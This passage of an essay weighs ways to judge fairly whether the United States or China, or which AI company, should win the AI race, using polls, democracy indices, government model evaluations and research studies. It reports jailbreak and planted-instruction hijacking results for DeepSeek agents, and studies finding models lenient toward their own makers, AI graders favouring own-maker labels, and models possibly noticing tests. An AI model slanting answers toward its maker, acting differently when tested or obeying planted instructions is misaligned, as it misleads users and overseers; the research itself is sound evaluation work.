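A fairer comparison would give every company's agents the same tasks, permissions and outside observers, who could read the complete logs. OpenAI has already let four organisations examine its systems from the inside. If other companies accepted the same assessors on the same terms, the results would show whose agents break the rules most often. That would be useful evidence about which company is most likely to keep control of a more powerful AI, but not about how it would use that control.

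### What people in other countries think

Most people are neither American nor Chinese, so they have less reason than Americans or Chinese people to favour one side. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) surveyed 25 countries. In the median country, 53 per cent of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

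Trust varied widely by country. At least six in ten people trusted the United States in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, while most of Europe distrusted it. More people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, but only 7 per cent of people in Japan trusted it. People in many countries outside Europe tended to trust the European Union, but a third or fewer did in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil.

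Pew asked about regulating AI, which isn't the same as winning a race to build it. Someone could trust Brussels to write good rules without wanting a European company to own a superintelligence. People may also have answered partly by how much they liked each country. In Turkey, 57 per cent of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. For China the figures were 55 and 21 per cent. Pew Research Center (2025) also found that in most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their own country to regulate AI.

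The Democracy Perception Index, an annual survey by the polling firm Nira Data, asks people for their overall view of various countries. In spring 2026 it covered more than 94,000 people in 98 countries. On a scale from −100 to +100, the United States had a net rating of −16 and China +7, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Two years earlier, the American figure had been +22. CEIAS's *Poll* (2026) attributes the change more to people thinking worse of America than to new enthusiasm for China.

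The United States leads China by 10 points in Pew's survey and trails it by 23 in the Democracy Perception Index. The surveys asked different questions in different countries, more than six months apart, so both results could be accurate. But each government can quote the survey that favors it, so the two sides would have to choose a survey before seeing its results. The Alliance of Democracies Foundation, which publishes the Democracy Perception Index, wants to strengthen democratic institutions, so a poor result for America is more convincing coming from the foundation than from Beijing.

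A fall of 38 points in two years suggests that people were mostly judging the current American government. The US constitution hadn't changed, but there had been new tariffs, a war with Iran and a quarrel over Greenland. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 can reasonably ignore that judgment, but someone who expects it in 2028 can't, because the same government would probably control it.

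### Democracy indices

Indices of how countries govern themselves are steadier than opinion polls. V-Dem, the research project behind the *Democracy Report 2026*, asks several experts on each country the same detailed questions, then uses a statistical model to correct for differences in how strictly the experts score. On these measures China scores far below the United States.

Beijing rejects the standard. In a 2021 white paper, it argued that a country's own people should decide whether it is democratic, and that China's system gets results. Its objection has some merit, since an index of liberal democracy will give a one-party state a low score however well it governs. But Beijing's own criterion is worse, because people can hardly give an independent opinion of a government that controls what they read about it. Democracy Without Borders warns that favourable answers in countries with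 restricted media may reflect what the state tells people.

Americans might also complain that the experts are biased, since academic experts lean left in many countries and may mark down governments they dislike. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert judgements with facts that are easier to count, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign in those facts of the worldwide decline in democracy that experts had reported. This is a reason to be cautious about the sharp fall in the American Congress's score mentioned earlier, though the fall also shows that V-Dem's experts don't simply favour America.

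The index's individual measures are more helpful here than its overall score. Whether a court can overrule the government and have its ruling obeyed is a question of fact, and a Chinese official could accept the answer while denying that it matters much. The index also measures how well a country protects its own people from their rulers, whereas the rest of the world needs protection from another country's rulers.

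### A government that tests its rival's AI

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had a clear stake in the result, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required it to study Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

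When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat tests like these, so CAISI would have risked being caught if it had invented the numbers.

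The choice of tests is easier to dispute. CAISI counted how often the models repeated misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party, and DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. A Chinese institute could count how often American models repeat misleading claims from Washington, and a fair comparison would include both. The results also depend on the language used. In a CAISI test with a larger set of questions, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English.

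CAISI has since made its tests more convincing. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before it had any results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models about two months old, but on CAISI's it was level with one about eight months old, the gap mentioned earlier. V4 Pro also did much worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two tests that the public can't see. On one, a programming test, it solved 44 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 78 per cent. Secret tests are harder to game because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair.

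CAISI also publishes results that favour the Chinese companies. V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models but seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese models. A competitor can evidently produce useful evidence about its rival if it commits itself in advance and publishes its methods. But these tests measure how capable and secure a model is today, and they provide almost no evidence about whether China or the United States would use a superintelligence well.

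### Whether AI models favour their own makers

A company could use its AI to make itself look good to hundreds of millions of people. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models favour their makers in this way. They registered their method in advance, then asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of the companies. Other AI models rated how favourable each answer was. Scores could range from −1, for a model that was as harsh as possible about its own maker and as kind as possible about the others, to 1 for the reverse.

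Models from four companies were more lenient toward their own maker. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15, followed by DeepSeek at 0.08, Anthropic at 0.05 and OpenAI at 0.04. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this for Alibaba, Meta or Google. In one example, they gave xAI's Grok a blog post about how Grok had looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Grok replied "No changes needed" when they asked how they should change their dealings with xAI as a result.

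If a company had done this on purpose, it would be a small but relevant sign of how it uses unchecked influence. But the experiment can't show the cause. Models might also pick up the habit from text written by the company's employees, or develop it without anyone intending it. For each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial. This could be progress, or those models could be better at noticing a test.

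*Value Leakage*, by Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), describes a similar bias. The researchers told models they were thinking of investing in a particular AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this question, and Google's were slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude, which makes Claude more likely to look bad.

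They also found a reason not to use an AI to judge the race. They asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as an Anthropic model's than to those labelled as an OpenAI model's. OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Hiding the names may work better. Finke and Casper didn't tell their AI raters which company's model had written each answer, and the raters showed no sign of favouring their own makers. But a judge can't decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic should win without knowing the names.

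### A panel from outside the race

The *Alabama* case suggests a procedure that nobody seems to have tried on this question. The United States and China, or two AI companies, could each appoint one member of a panel and let countries outside the race appoint the rest. The two sides would agree on the criteria first. The panel would also need to be free to find neither victory acceptable, because requiring it to choose one would assume that someone ought to win.

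Finding neutral members for the panel would be difficult. Almost every country buys its AI from one side or the other, and many depend on one of them for trade or defence. The European Union, which some might propose because of Pew's figures, has its own AI company, Mistral, and its own ambitions. A partial remedy is to draw members by lot from a long list and let each side reject a few, as lawyers do with jurors. Neither side could then choose the panel, though its members would still have opinions.

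Agreeing on the criteria would be even harder. Britain and America could agree in 1871 because only money and pride were at stake, and Britain could accept losing. A government that thinks a rival's victory would mean permanent tyranny has no reason to accept criteria by which it might lose, and no panel could make it give up the race afterwards. A verdict might still influence countries that haven't taken a side, including some that make parts for advanced chips.

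### Research that opponents design together

Psychologists sometimes settle disputes through what Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. Researchers who disagree design a study together and say in advance which results would change their minds, so neither side can later dismiss the method because it dislikes the answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to this in August 2025, when they published the results of testing each other's models for dangerous behaviour. But each used its own tests and wrote its own report, so either could have chosen tests on which its rival looked bad. In a joint study, they might agree that a company whose agents broke the rules more than twice as often as the other's would have to stop claiming to be the more careful one.

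Such a study might not change many minds about the larger question. The Forecasting Research Institute once brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't to spend weeks discussing why they disagreed. The median worried participant began with a 25 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 20 per cent. The median sceptic began at about 0.1 per cent and barely moved. But the two groups did identify some possible events before 2030 that would bring their views closer. American and Chinese researchers might do the same for the question of who should win. They could ask, for instance, what Beijing would have to do in the next three years to make an American less afraid of a Chinese victory.

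### Forecasts for each winner

Forecasters could estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if the United States finished first, and how likely if China did. Only one of the two forecasts would ever be tested, but since forecasters don't know which one, they have a reason to make both carefully.

The larger problem is that accurate answers could still mislead. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, with invented numbers. In 200 of them, a war over Taiwan destroys the American lead, and China finishes first in 120. In the other 800 there is no war, and China finishes first in only 80. Half of the futures with a war end in catastrophe, as do a tenth of the others, whoever wins. China then finishes first in 200 futures, of which 68 end in catastrophe, or 34 per cent. The United States finishes first in 800, of which 112 end in catastrophe, or 14 per cent. A Chinese victory would look more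 than twice as dangerous, although in this example the added danger comes from the war and the winner makes no difference.

Forecasters could try to correct for this by asking about futures that differ only in who wins, but nobody could ever check those forecasts. Forecasts of catastrophe are also hard to reward, because a forecaster who correctly predicts human extinction can't collect the prize. Conditional forecasts would work better for smaller and earlier events, such as whether a company keeps its outside assessors in the first year after it takes a clear lead.

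### Choosing without knowing one's side

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls suggested that people judge a society as if they didn't know what their place in it would be. People applying this test to the AI race would ask which winner they would prefer if they might turn out to be anyone in the world.

About 4 per cent of people are American and 17 per cent are Chinese, so a person chosen at random has a 79 per cent chance of being neither. Suppose that an American victory is worth 1 to Americans, 0.5 to Chinese people and 0.7 to everyone else, and that a Chinese victory is worth 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 to the same groups. Averaged over the world's population, the American victory is worth 0.68 and the Chinese one 0.63. If the two figures for everyone else are swapped, the averages become about 0.60 for an American victory and 0.70 for a Chinese one. The result depends mostly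 on how the winner would treat people outside both countries, and the measures discussed above provide very little information about that.

The choice can also depend on whether people in this position follow Harsanyi, who thought they should choose the highest average, as above, or Rawls, who thought they should make the worst-off group as well off as possible. In both versions of the example, the worst-off are Chinese people after an American victory, at 0.5, and Americans after a Chinese one, at 0.4. Rawls's rule therefore favours the American victory in both versions, while Harsanyi's favours the American victory in one and the Chinese victory in the other.

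The exercise seems to affect people's choices. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found in 2019 that Americans who had first reasoned this way were more willing to give to a charity that would cure two people in India instead of one that would cure one person in the United States. But an American official who imagines being Kenyan still has to guess what a Chinese victory would be like for Kenyans, probably from an American point of view.

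The American companies are already in something like this state of ignorance, because the lead changes every few weeks and none of them knows who will be ahead when it matters. Each therefore has a reason to support rules that would protect it if it lost, such as outside audits of whichever company was ahead. Such rules wouldn't show which company would be the best winner, but they would make the question less important. This approach would probably work less well between the United States and China, because both know who is ahead now.

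### What a test can't show

Even a perfect procedure could observe only one outcome of the race, whereas a drug trial can compare many patients who took a medicine with many who didn't. If an American company builds the first superintelligence, people will see how the company uses it, but they will never see how a Chinese company would have used it. Even if the American victory went badly, that wouldn't prove that a Chinese one would have gone better.

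How a competitor behaves before winning is also an uncertain guide to what it would do afterward. Competitors that need customers, allies and staff have a reason to behave well whatever their intentions, and a decisive advantage would remove that reason. Competitors would also have an incentive to cheat on any test that affected who won.

In a few past cases, one side had unusual power over its rivals. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it didn't use them to force the Soviet Union to submit. This is some of the best evidence of American restraint. But the United States had only about 50 bombs in the middle of 1948, and Soviet armies could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The United States might have acted differently if it had been certain of winning with few losses. China has had no comparable advantage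 in modern times, so its record can't be fairly compared with America's.

A test can't settle disputes about values either, such as the earlier one over how bad a comfortable dictatorship would be.

### Questions that a test could settle

An outside test could still answer several narrower questions. Assessors could give each side's agents the same tasks and find out whose break the rules most often. Lawyers could establish who can dismiss each chief executive and what that would take. If companies opened their accounts, auditors could measure how much computing power each uses for safety. Anyone with Finke and Casper's code could check whether next year's models still treat their makers leniently. Researchers could ask people in a hundred countries which winner they would prefer, and why, instead of inferring their preference from questions about regulation or general favorability.

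Governments could settle some questions about each other too. Very large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, so outside observers could judge whether China had begun to concentrate its computing power for a national AGI project. If it hadn't, that would weaken one common argument for the United States to hurry, whatever anyone thought of the Communist Party.

The answers would be most useful for estimating how likely each competitor is to keep control of its AI, which mattered a great deal in the earlier comparison of an American and a Chinese victory. Shared tests could narrow that dispute, but only if developers in both countries gave the same testers access.
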